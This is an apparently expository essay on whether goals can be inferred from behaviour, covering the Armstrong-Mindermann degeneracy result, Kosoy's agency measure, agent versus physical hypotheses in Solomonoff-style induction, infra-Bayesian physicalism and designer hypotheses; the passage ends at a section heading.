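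The simplest reading may sometimes even be the opposite of the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann do not give this example, but suppose Ana always keeps her room as near to 20 degrees as possible. One program calculates the distance from 20 and picks the action that makes it smallest. If we read the distance as her reward and the rest of the program as her planner, Ana wants extreme temperatures and fails every time. The sensible reading is that she maximises minus the distance, which needs an extra minus sign. We cannot learn from a program's length whether a person wants or avoids a quantity in it.

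### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

A short rule can't solve this problem. Requiring people to succeed more often than they fail would exclude the perfect minimiser, but it can't separate the ordinary reading of Ben from the reversed one if the two situations are equally common, because in each reading he acts well in one situation and badly in the other. We prefer the ordinary reading because we know that visible food is tempting. Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name would still leave slightly altered versions of them.

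Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour would, if the observer knows the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the two rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell which is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer can infer that it is larger only if they already know the person is over-optimistic.

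An alternative to specifying a person's bias in advance is to learn how they plan from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to do this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their method could recover the reward better than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a learned approximation lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained, so they recommend combining learning with what is already known about human biases.

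Even an observer who assumes perfect rationality and knows the reward may not know what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has learned the exact success rates of two treatments, 40% for the first and 60% for the second. The AI must then treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observed so far. In one model, the success rates for the new patients are 20% and 80%, so the AI should choose the second treatment. In the other, they are 80% and 40%, so it should choose the first. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned cannot predict its choice.

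This kind of ignorance has limits, though. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour is enough to rule out a decision in a new setting. Ruling one out tends to be easier when the new condition was common in the old data. Unlike Ben's reward, we can also test the AI's beliefs by giving it the new patients and seeing which treatment it chooses.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens can beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have judged the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead a rational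 player to call.

If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to tell the two explanations apart. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A human brain has no labels, so the observer would first have to find out what each pattern of activity represents.

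Asking people what they want does not solve this problem, because speaking is also an action. If Ben says he wishes he ate fewer biscuits, that statement is already part of his policy, and a reversed planner that produces the opposite of what he wants can also produce misleading statements. To use his words as evidence, we have to assume that people usually know what they want and are honest about it. That assumption is reasonable, but we cannot establish it by observing Ben's behaviour alone.

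### Measuring agency by what it would take to do as well

Vanessa Kosoy, who also developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of learners without a privileged place in the world, thinks that behaviour can reveal a goal if the agent is good enough at pursuing it. Her proposed measure of agency compares how well a policy does with how long a program would have to be to do equally well. Let $U$ be a goal, and let $M$ be a universal machine that fixes the agent's starting beliefs. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

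$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big[\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big],$$

where the minimum covers all policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ at $U$, judged by the beliefs that $M$ supplies. The "sup" means that we use the goal and beliefs that give the highest score.

Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to write, and a certain goal with its beliefs takes 50. If no program shorter than 800 bits does as well at that goal, the policy scores at least 800 − 50 = 750. A goal made to fit the policy would take about 1,000 bits, and the policy's own 1,000-bit program does as well as possible at it, so the score is about zero. A goal that gives zero reward for everything also gains nothing, since a trivial program does equally well.

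The measure avoids the degenerate readings by assuming that an agent's goal can be stated briefly and that the agent is unusually hard to match at achieving it. Because of this assumption about rationality, the measure cannot find goals that an agent pursues badly. If Ben's goal is to leave biscuits alone, "never eat biscuits" is a short program that does better than Ben, so this goal does not raise his score. Kosoy expects accurate inference only in the limit of very high scores, where the agent is close to optimal.

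Critics have objected that powerful agents may score low, because explicit optimisers have short programs. Consider a program that approximates AIXI for a goal $U$. It consists of a general search procedure of $C$ bits, the goal, and a number that determines how long to search. A fast-growing function such as Ackermann's can turn a small number $k$ into a search far longer than any physical computer could perform, so the program's length is only about

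$$C+K(U)+\log_2 k.$$

If the goal that gives the highest score is at most $C$ bits shorter than $U$, subtracting its length leaves a score of at most $2C+\log_2 k$. If the goal is more than $C$ bits shorter, the same search procedure aimed at that goal should do at least as well, and the program for that search is also short, which limits the score to $C+\log_2 k$. With $C=1{,}000$ and $k=1{,}000$, the score is at most about 2,010 bits. AIXI itself, which the program approximates, has an infinite score. This is not a complete proof, because the second case assumes that direct optimisation works at least as well for the shorter goal.

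For the same reason, ideal agents are simple hypotheses for a reflective universal learner. Kosoy accepts the objection and treats the formula as a toy model. She thinks a realistic version should also count computing time, so that a short program that runs an astronomically long search would no longer be a simple way to match an agent. That requires a prior suited to limited computing power, and finding one is an open problem in her research programme.

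She also conjectured that the actions of an ideal agent like AIXI determine its goal, apart from local changes of scale. This is false as stated, because changing the rewards that would follow an action the agent never takes doesn't affect its behaviour, as long as those rewards stay low enough. For example, a perfect go player might consider some bizarre position slightly worse than an ordinary loss, and no game would ever reveal this. Kosoy thinks a weaker version may still be true.

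### Predicting Ben without knowing what he wants

A universal learner can predict Ben without solving any of this, just as it can predict a matching-pennies opponent without deciding whether the opponent is an agent or a rule. The learner can take whichever program best predicts Ben and rewrite it as a perfect maximiser, a perfect minimiser or a planner without a reward, with no change to its forecasts.

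AIXI does not need to choose among these readings either, unless its reward depends on what Ben wants. A learner that had to help Ben would need to know what he would do if he stopped making mistakes. On the ordinary reading, he would leave the biscuits on the table. On the reversed reading, he would eat the ones in the cupboard, and on the perfect-maximiser reading, he would change nothing. Ben's behaviour cannot show which answer is right, so the learner's odds among them remain the same as in its prior.

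## Comparing an agent hypothesis with a physical one

A universal learner could predict Ben's behaviour from what he wants and how he plans, or by simulating the atoms in his brain. In his best-known defence of the first method, Dennett imagines beings who can rely entirely on the second.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the objection, Martians know physics so well that they can predict what happens on Wall Street from its subatomic particles, down to the ink marks that record the day's closing prices. They can do this without needing to assume that anyone wants or believes anything. If people count as believers only because treating them as believers helps us predict them, it seems that they would not be believers for the Martians.

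Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by other people as well, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In his view, Martians who don't see this pattern do not understand what they predicted.

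He then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen and says, in effect, that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. The human listener predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracing the car through every junction, including a near collision five miles away. Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as having beliefs.

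A learner with unlimited computing power gains nothing from the labour that the agent hypothesis saves in predicting what happens in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. A correct physical simulation also already contains the pattern in the stockbroker's order that the Martians overlooked, because if we change the finger movements and run it again, the market ends up in the same place.

The agent hypothesis still saves information, because unlimited computing power doesn't supply missing facts about the initial state. To trace the car, the Martian has to know the state of everything for miles around. A universal learner has to write those facts into its hypothesis, infer them from other observations, or treat them as chance and accept the surprise. The human listener needs one side of a telephone call and some general knowledge of husbands and bosses.

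### Patterns measured in bits

Dennett's criterion in *Real Patterns* (1991) is closer to how the learner scores hypotheses. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit. In his example, two gamblers, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a noisy picture. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and is wrong only 5% of the time. Dennett accepts both patterns as real because both men get rich, and Jones can add that his method takes less work.

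A universal learner would favour whichever description has the lower total when its length in bits is added to the surprise, also in bits, of the dots it predicts. Suppose Jones is wrong about a third of the dots. Each dot then adds 0.92 bits of surprise on average to his total, against 0.29 for Brown. Even if Brown's description is 200 bits longer, it has the lower total after 317 dots.

Dennett's main example is a chess computer in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The machine would cover about ten trillion cells. He calls the compression "stupendous" because finding White's best move in one's head is so much easier than updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. But this again measures saved calculation, and the difference in length between the two hypotheses, in bits, is much smaller. The rule of the game takes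 one line, and a fairly short program can lay out the cells if the machine consists of a few repeated components running an ordinary chess program. The physical hypothesis is longer mainly because it includes the building instructions and the rule for reading moves off the grid, which might take thousands of bits but not trillions.

### Charging for running time

One could object that a theory of learning ought to count labour. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, complains that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative also penalises slow programs. In a simple version, we divide a program's weight by its running time $t$, so that its total becomes

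$$K(\nu)+\log_2 t-\log_2\nu(x).$$

Each doubling of the running time then adds a penalty of one bit. Dennett's saved labour therefore has some value, but surprisingly little, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Updating three trillion cells 300,000 times takes about $2^{60}$ steps. If an ordinary chess program finds the same move in a billion steps, or about $2^{30}$, the saving is worth 30 bits.

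The penalty can be far larger for real physics. With the known general methods, the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system exactly roughly doubles with each added particle, even if each particle has only two states. Each particle therefore adds about one bit to the penalty, and a human brain contains around $10^{26}$ atoms. Perfect planners are penalised too. By Claude Shannon's estimate, the three-line program that searches every possible game of chess has at least $10^{120}$ games to examine, which adds about 400 bits. So a speed prior would tend to favour agents that plan with moderate effort over both flawless planners and simulations of the agents' atoms.

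In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) prove that a learner using their variant of the speed prior can predict data from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. They also prove that no program can compute the prior itself in polynomial time, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an opponent that uses the same prior. AIXI has the same limitation with opponents equal to itself, though AIXI, unlike this learner, isn't computable. For Schmidhuber's original speed prior, they prove that the learner can predict deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time, but leave open how well it does when chance is involved.

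### Two totals

The universal prior does not penalise running time, so the comparison depends only on how long each hypothesis is and how surprising the data are under it. The length of a physical hypothesis comes from describing its laws, its initial conditions and a bridge rule, which specifies which events in the simulated world are the learner's observations. The length of an agent hypothesis comes from describing the agent's goal, its beliefs and an interface, which specifies which parts of the data are the agent's choices. The data remain somewhat surprising under both hypotheses.

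Nobody has measured these quantities for a real person or machine, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the agent hypothesis takes 350 bits, which is possible if a program can call on a ready-made ideal agent through a reflective oracle, and leaves 0.20 bits of surprise per decision. The physical hypothesis takes 600 bits for its laws, 1,400 for initial conditions and 400 for the bridge rule, and leaves 0.05 bits per decision. Roughly speaking, the first gives each actual choice a probability of 87% and the second gives it 97%. After $n$ decisions the totals are

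$$350+0.20\,n\quad\text{and}\quad 2400+0.05\,n.$$

They are equal when $n=2050/0.15$, or about 13,700 decisions. For a chess player who makes 40 moves a game, that is more than 340 games. Before then the agent hypothesis is ahead, by 1,900 bits after the first thousand decisions. The odds reverse abruptly, from about a thousand to one for the agent hypothesis to a thousand to one for the physical one, over 134 decisions centred on the crossing.

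Suppose the learner has also watched stars and falling stones for years. It already needs the laws and the initial conditions to predict those, so extending the physical hypothesis to the chess player takes only the 400 bits of location. The agent hypothesis still takes 350 bits, and it works alongside the physics to predict only the player's decisions. The physical hypothesis catches up after 333 decisions, or about eight games. A learner that has seen only chess records would keep treating the player as an agent for much longer than one with wide experience of the physical world, even though both see the same moves.

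### Hybrids

These are not the only candidates. A program can treat the player as an agent and add some physiology, such as the effect of lost sleep on how far ahead the player looks. Suppose this takes another 150 bits and reduces the surprise to 0.08 bits per decision. The totals, again with invented figures and with no physics learned beforehand, are:

| Decisions | Agent | Agent with physiology | Physics |
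|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 370 | 508 | 2,405 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 580 | 2,450 |
| 10,000 | 2,350 | 1,300 | 2,900 |
| 100,000 | 20,350 | 8,500 | 7,400 |

The hybrid has the lowest total from about 1,250 decisions to about 63,000. Other programs could fall between the hybrid and either extreme, each with a little more detail about the body and a little less surprise than the one before, so the learner might never have to choose directly between the pure agent and the pure simulation.

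In the table, the learner starts with a simple outline of the player and treats the rest as chance. Wyeth has asked whether universal learners generally behave this way. The question, which is still open, is whether in a world with simple large-scale structure but complicated parts, the updated weight first concentrates on hypotheses that capture the structure and treat the parts as random.

The usual error bound doesn't settle this, because it would allow a total error of about 700 million if the shortest program for a person's behaviour were a billion bits long. Dominance gives a better guarantee. Because the 350-bit agent hypothesis is one of the learner's hypotheses, the learner's total surprise after $n$ decisions is at most $350+0.20\,n$ on the figures above, so it never falls more than 350 bits behind the agent hypothesis. This guarantee leaves open Wyeth's question, which is about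 which programs produce the learner's forecasts.

### Why nobody can measure the totals

Invented figures are hard to replace with real ones. Writing a 350-bit program for an agent shows that the agent takes at most 350 bits. It is harder to show that no shorter program exists, because no general method can calculate the length of the shortest one. Someone might also still find a physical hypothesis of 340 bits.

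The lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine. If a different but equally valid machine adds 1,000 bits to the agent hypothesis and leaves the physical one unchanged, the crossing moves from about 13,700 decisions to 7,000.

The two hypotheses also often predict different things. An agent hypothesis about a chess computer predicts its moves but not the temperature of its case. To compare it with a physical hypothesis by Bayes' rule, we must give both the same data, and the result depends on which data we choose. Suppose a thermometer reading accompanies every move, and the physical hypothesis predicts it 0.5 bits better than the rough statistics attached to the agent hypothesis. The physical hypothesis then gains 0.65 bits per decision instead of 0.15, and the two become equally probable after about 3,150 decisions.

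How the data arrive matters just as much. The agent hypothesis is short partly because chess moves reach the learner as symbols. If the learner watches the player through a camera, the program has to turn "knight to f3" into thousands of pixels, including those that show the player's sleeve and its shadow on the board. A sensible program would do this in the obvious way, using physics to produce the picture and a goal to choose the move.

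Even a clear result would not show whether an agent is present. A perfect simulation of Ben's atoms contains Ben and his liking for biscuits, although neither is written explicitly in the program. If the physical hypothesis wins by a thousand bits, the learner has found a better way to predict Ben, but no evidence that he lacks goals. If an agent program and a physical program make the same predictions, the learner does not need to choose between them, as with the opponent in matching pennies.

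### The cost of finding oneself

The bridge rule is the least familiar part of a physical hypothesis. Physicists write their laws in terms of fields and particles, but the learner receives pixels. Picking out a place and time takes fairly few bits, about 268 for one cubic metre in the observable universe and about 59 for one second since the Big Bang. Translating fields into pixels may take many more. Kosoy, in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, describes this translation as "something monstrous" compared with the elegant equations of physics.

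One reply is that a penalty of a few hundred or even a few thousand bits hardly matters, since the learner overcomes it after a limited amount of surprise. Kosoy regards the size of the bridge rule as a sign of a deeper problem. The case for trusting short programs was that the world follows simple laws, but the correct hypothesis is no longer simple once it includes the bridge rule.

Her example is a towel that someone throws over the learner's camera. One hypothesis is that physics works normally until every pixel goes black, and then one of the constants of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd because the laws would have to single out one camera, but "all pixels black" is a very short phrase in the learner's own terms. If the exception adds 20 bits, the learner gives it odds of about one in a million. No observation can lower those odds before the first towel lands, because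 until then the hypothesis makes the same predictions as ordinary physics.

Kosoy adds that such a learner cannot use the fact that evolution explains the learner's existence, because its data begin when its sensors switch on. This does limit the learner, but it could still come to accept evolution because the theory predicts where fossils lie and how bacteria respond to antibiotics.

The writer Rob Bensinger criticised Solomonoff induction on similar grounds. A learning machine is a physical process like any other, but the theory treats its observations as data arriving from the world and gives it no reason to think of them as events in its own hardware. If engineers fitted a second camera, for example, a learner that understood itself as a machine could work out what the new signals were. Some of Bensinger's critics replied that observers need no special rule. We can already ask whether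 a computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem, and whether an object is running the learner's own program is the same kind of question. That seems right, but there is no agreed general method for answering either question.

### Worlds with many observers

Hutter argues that a complete theory of everything must be partly subjective, because it has to include the observer's location. A program of a few lines can print every finite string of bits in turn, so its output includes a perfect record of everything the learner will ever see. But specifying where that record is takes about as many bits as the record itself, so the theory predicts nothing. Hutter therefore judges a theory by the combined length of its descriptions of the world and the observer.

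The same accounting gives definite answers to some puzzles about observers. In a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each man knows the set-up, but the rooms are dark, so he doesn't know the colour of his beard.

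Suppose a reflective universal learner is in one of the rooms, and that the shortest programs describe the world first and then the learner's place in it. Specifying the coin's result takes one bit and, after heads, specifying the man takes another. The probabilities are therefore 50% for the man after tails and 25% for each man after heads. If the lights come on and the learner sees a black beard, the probability of tails rises to two thirds. With a million men after heads, specifying one of them would take about 20 bits in addition to the coin's one, but their combined weight would still be 50%, so adding men does not make heads more probable.

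The learner would put more than an equal share of the weight on being the first of the million, though, because "the first man" is a shorter address than "the 738,241st man". The calculation also depends on programs dividing neatly into a world and an address. The shortest program might reuse the code for the laws as part of the address, and then we could not measure the lengths of the two parts separately.

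### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller removes the difficulty by reversing the order of explanation. We usually assume that a computable world produces the observations, and prove that universal induction learns to predict them. In *Law without law* (2018), Müller assumes only that Solomonoff induction gives the correct chances for what an observer will experience next, not that a world produces those experiences. He proves that, in the long run and with high probability, the observer's experiences will look as if they came from a simple, computable process with probabilistic laws, in which the observer is one variable among others.

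Müller discusses other minds using an example of two guinea pigs, Abby and Bambi. Abby sees Bambi, and the laws of Abby's apparent world give probabilities for Bambi's next brain state. But Bambi is also an observer, so the postulate separately gives probabilities for what Bambi will experience. The two sets of probabilities need not agree at first, but Müller proves that under certain assumptions they converge as the record of Bambi's states grows. If Abby is then almost certain to see Bambi watch the sun rise, Bambi is almost certain to see the sunrise.

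Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) develops the idea into a framework with two postulates, which several mathematical models can satisfy. Some cosmological models contain far more Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of random fluctuations, than ordinary brains. Müller concludes that nobody should ever bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. He accepts that other people could not check some of his predictions, but argues that the framework's success in ordinary physics would be evidence for them.

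Müller's theorem explains why a simple world should appear at all, whereas an ordinary physical hypothesis assumes one. It doesn't help Abby choose between an agent hypothesis and a physical one. Her best program for Bambi could simulate a brain or describe a guinea pig that wants lettuce, and the convergence result would hold for either as long as the probabilities were right.

### Agents among the world's computations

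Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, keeps the physical world but drops the bridge rule. Each hypothesis describes the world without referring to the learner's sensors. The learner, which knows its own source code, then searches that world for places where the code is running. If the code is running there with a red room as input, the hypothesis predicts that the learner will see a red room.

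This requires a test of whether a world runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel's test, the bridge transform, compares how the world would be if the program had different outputs. To check whether a hypothesis predicts the red room, the learner first supposes that its own program responds to a red room by raising the left hand, then that it responds by raising the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world is running the program on that input.

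The test can also give intermediate answers. Suppose a lamp has a 90% chance of lighting if a program outputs 1, and a 20% chance if it outputs 0. The two sets of probabilities overlap by 30%, so the chance that the world is not running the program is at most 30%. If the lamp were equally likely to light in both cases, the learner would have no evidence that the program was running.

The comparison makes sense only if the learner can treat the program's output as unknown. Each hypothesis is therefore a joint belief about physical states and program outputs, and it can contain a set of probability distributions instead of the single one used in ordinary Bayesian theory. The learner judges each policy by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. This use of sets and worst cases is the "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory. With a single distribution, the test would count almost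 every program as running.

The test depends only on whether a program runs, not on how many copies are running. Kosoy defends this in the AXRP interview with a series of examples. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies of a program. The count is less clear when the servers stand side by side, or when a single machine calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Kosoy concludes that the number of copies has no clear meaning.

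We can apply the same test to other agents. A world runs a chess program on a position if the board would look different had the program chosen another move. A physical hypothesis then implies the agent, so the two are no longer rivals. The test also captures what the Martians missed, since it depends on how the stockbroker's decision affects the market and not on which fingers dial. But the learner has to know which program to look for. It has its own source code, while nobody has Ben's, so it would still need a way to propose programs and decide which of them have goals. Kosoy's measure of agency is a natural candidate for the second task.

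The theory is also unfinished. When Kosoy and Appel published it, they had not proved any bound on how much such an agent loses while learning about its world.

### The monotonicity problem

The theory implies the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy calls the theory's weirdest and most controversial feature. For an agent of this kind, running more programs must always be at least as good as running fewer, so the agent can never prefer that a program not run.

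It follows from how the bridge transform handles ignorance. A description of the world in terms of atoms might leave out smaller things that are running extra programs. The learner can be certain that a program is running, because it can see the effects of the output, but it can never be certain that a program is not running. Since it judges every policy by the worst case, a program it disliked would be running in that case whatever it did, so the preference could never affect its choices.

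The results conflict with what most people value. Such an agent could not want a life of pure misery to end, or think any world worse than no world at all. If it cared only about its own experiences, death would be the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself could never do harm. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something in the mathematics may be wrong, or that an agent might give some probability to an afterlife, so that death was no longer the worst case. They also consider accepting the principle as it stands, but think this the least plausible response. A simple change to the mathematics would remove the principle, but it would also break the rule that a more detailed description of the world should never make the learner less certain about which programs are running.

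The same asymmetry limits the search for other minds. The learner can establish that its world contains a certain player if the chessboard depends on what that player's program decides. But it can't rule the player out when nothing it can see depends on the program, because the player may exist at a level of detail that the hypothesis leaves out.

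## The hypothesis that an agent designed the world

A designer hypothesis starts from an agent and derives the laws of the world, or the data themselves, from what that agent wants. A reflective universal learner can describe an ideal agent in a constant number of bits plus the bits for its goal and beliefs, so such a hypothesis could be very short. The learner might therefore favour a designer over laws as the explanation for order in its data, just because the designer takes fewer bits to describe. This inference does not appear in the papers that introduce reflective learners, but it follows from their construction of agents.

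Suppose that a set of laws $L$ predicts the data well, and that a designer with goal $u$ would have chosen exactly those laws. Let $c$ be the length of everything about the designer except the goal. This includes the agent, its beliefs about what each choice would lead to, and the statement that its choice fixes the laws. The designer hypothesis then outweighs the laws alone if

$$K(u)+c<K(L).$$

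The main difficulty in meeting the condition is finding a short goal that leads to the right laws. The constant $c$ is a lesser obstacle, because it is fixed and laws can be long.

### A goal made to fit the data

Suppose the learner sees a thousand coin tosses with no pattern. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, they carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A designer who wanted exactly this sequence would make it certain, but describing that goal means listing all thousand tosses, which takes about 1,000 bits. Counting both the hypothesis and the surprise, the designer explanation is longer by about $c$.

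A short goal could still fit a long random record by luck. But if the coin is fair, the probability that any designer hypothesis ever has a total of length and surprise at least 20 bits below the coin's surprise is at most one in $2^{20}$, about one in a million. This bound covers all designer hypotheses together because their weights add up to at most one. The same bound applies if the data come from laws instead of a coin, with the surprise under the true laws replacing the coin's surprise. This comparison leaves out the length of the laws, $K(L)$. Once that length is counted, the designer's total can be lower than the laws' total by at most $K(L)$ bits, luck aside.

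Critics of theism have objected that an all-powerful designer would have to want everything we observe, down to the position of each pebble on a beach. One can reply that the designer cared about a few things and left the rest to chance. This answers the objection, but it makes the positions of the pebbles exactly as improbable as they are under the laws alone. The pebbles therefore don't favour the design hypothesis, and the comparison again depends on the laws.

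### An agent who wills the laws

Deists believe that God set up the laws of nature and has never intervened since. A program for this hypothesis could contain the laws and a short wrapper in which an agent wants precisely these laws to hold. If the wrapper takes 30 bits, the prior odds are $2^{30}$ to one, or about a billion to one, in favour of the program that contains only the laws. Both programs give the same probability to every observation, so no observation changes these odds.

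Adding motives to the hypothesis leaves the odds roughly unchanged. The designer might want these laws because they are beautiful, or because they lead to whales, but each motive adds bits, and the weights of all possible motives add up to at most one. Ostrowick (2017) similarly argues in *Whether God Exists* that each new variety of theism takes up a share of the available probability, which leaves less for the others.

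The figure of 30 bits is invented, and the true figure would depend on what else the learner's theory contains. If its best theory simulates atoms, the code for an ideal agent has to be added from scratch. If that took 300 bits, the odds against the designer would be about $10^{90}$ to one. But a theory that predicts people as agents already contains that code, and might need only ten more bits to apply it to the laws, which would reduce the odds to about a thousand to one. So although evidence cannot distinguish a theory from the same theory with a designer added, it can favour a theory to which a designer can be added with few extra bits.

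These odds may not be degrees of belief. If we give each distinct set of forecasts one weight, as the formula $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$ does, the two programs count as one hypothesis and the designer has no separate weight. The odds appear only when we feed random bits to the universal machine and ask which program produced the data. Wyeth has come to think that programs matter in this theory mostly as a way to construct probability distributions, whether or not the universe is computable. On that view, we needn't treat the share of programs that include a designer as the probability that one exists.

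### A short goal that implies the laws

The design hypothesis has a real advantage only if the designer's goal is much shorter to describe than the laws. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the laws take 600 bits and $c$ is 30.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| The laws alone | 600 |
| An agent wants exactly these laws | 600 + 30 = 630 |
| An agent has a 400-bit goal, which these laws satisfy best | 400 + 30 = 430 |
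| An agent has a 400-bit goal, which $2^{300}$ sets of laws satisfy equally well | 400 + 30 + 300 = 730 |
| The world follows whichever laws best satisfy the 400-bit goal, and there is no agent | 400 + 10 = 410 |

If the goal singles out the right laws, the designer hypothesis is 170 bits ahead of the laws alone, and the odds in its favour are more than $10^{51}$ to one. If many sets of laws satisfy the goal equally well, the program needs another 300 bits to specify which of them the agent chose. With $N$ equally good sets of laws, the condition for the designer to be ahead is

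$$K(u)+c+\log_2 N<K(L).$$

Leibniz proposed a goal of this kind. He thought God chose the world that is simplest in its hypotheses and richest in its phenomena. This goal can be stated in one English sentence, but a program would need a measure of richness, and nobody has shown that any such measure leads to the laws we observe. Critics have argued that our world does not look like the best way to achieve any goal simpler than the equations of physics.

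Even with a suitable goal, the learner would not need the agent. The last row of the table has the same goal written as a rule for selecting laws, and it is 20 bits shorter than the hypothesis with an agent. Physics already has rules that look like goals. According to the principle of least action, a body moving between two points usually follows the path that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. Maupertuis, who published a version of the principle in the 1740s, took it as evidence for God. Physicists still use the principle, but without adding an agent to explain it.

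One could reply that a designer who knows everything, can do anything and chooses only once is hardly more than a search for the best option. In that case the 430-bit and 410-bit programs are almost the same, and we could call either one a designer or a law. The tests of agency do not settle which it is, because with a fixed number of extra bits a program can redescribe any planner as a device.

The apparent fine-tuning of physics for life raises the same question with larger numbers. *Religious and Scientific Faith in Simplicity* (Page, 2008) describes a conjecture that string theory allows an enormous number of effective laws, so that specifying ours might take between 100 and 10,000 digits (roughly 330 to 33,000 bits). A designer who wanted living things would explain many of those bits. However, if every set of laws is realised somewhere, the learner can save the same bits by giving its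 own location as "a region with living things". Both hypotheses need a definition of a living thing and enough bits to pick out one of the regions that qualify, so the only difference is the $c$ that the designer adds.

### A designer who intervenes

Evidence can support or count against the hypothesis that a designer acts within the world. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a designer hypothesis gives a 90% chance of rain on any day when people perform a certain ceremony. Each ceremony followed by rain shifts the odds towards the designer hypothesis by $\log_2(0.9/0.2)$, or 2.17 bits, and each one followed by a dry day shifts them away by 3 bits. If the ceremony has no effect, we expect rain on two of every ten ceremony days, which would shift the odds against the hypothesis by nearly 20 bits, a factor of more than 800,000. If the ceremony does work as the hypothesis predicts, the hypothesis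 gains 1.65 bits per ceremony on average, so it would take about 61 ceremonies to offset a description 100 bits longer than its rival's.

Irregular interventions take more bits to describe than regular ones. In *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, Chiang and Wyeth penalize a hypothesis that switches between predictors according to the number of bits needed to describe when it switches. Interventions at every new moon have a short description, but specifying 20 unrelated days out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits, or about ten per intervention. So even if the designer's goal makes a miracle certain on an arbitrary date, the miracle supports the designer hypothesis only if its probability would otherwise have been below about one in a thousand.

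Believers in the ceremony don't need a theory of everything else that happens, because their hypothesis can work as a sleeping expert, a model that makes predictions only some of the time. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, turns such a model into a complete hypothesis by using the learner's own forecasts whenever the model makes no prediction. The learner's total surprise can exceed that of the complete hypothesis by at most the length of the model's program plus a constant. So if the ceremony does bring rain, a reflective learner will come to predict the rain even if nothing computable governs the rest of its data. An ordinary universal learner may not. Kusum cites an earlier result that such a learner can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before if no rule governs the other bits, although a rescaled version of its predictor succeeds.

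After ten ceremonies without rain, believers might add that the designer responds only to sincere participants, or never when somebody is keeping records. Each condition adds bits to the hypothesis and leaves it with fewer predictions. If the conditions exclude every day on which anyone could check, its forecasts are the same as those of the laws alone, and the odds between the two stop changing. The hypothesis that the designer will first act on day one million also can't be tested until then, but specifying the date adds around 20 bits.

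### What the reflective oracle changes

A hypothesis that includes a designer can be short even without the reflective oracle, because the ordinary universal prior doesn't penalise computation either. An ordinary program can list all sets of laws up to 1,000 bits long, run each for $10^{100}$ steps, count whatever the designer values, and select the laws with the highest count. The loop is short, and $10^{100}$ takes few bits to write. Describing a designer who can work out exactly what each set of laws leads to takes little more than this loop. The oracle can shorten such a hypothesis only by the length of the loop and its time limit, which may be a few dozen bits.

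The oracle makes a larger difference for a designer who is uncertain, because only a program with an oracle can look up a universal learner's beliefs. Looking them up generally adds little length: Kusum proves that if a program computes a hypothesis from the reflective learner's forecasts, the hypothesis is at most a constant longer than the program. A designer who shares the learner's beliefs could also try to steer its forecasts, a danger separate from the question of explaining the laws.

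Wyeth compares oracle programs to Lego blocks because any two of them can be joined. One can attach an ideal agent to a set of laws as easily as to a chess game. But the oracle is equally useful for hypotheses without a designer. A rule such as "the world follows whichever laws have the highest expected number of living things" can make the same query as an agent that wants living things. The oracle can therefore make a short goal more useful without making it more likely that someone has that goal.

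### Are minds simple?

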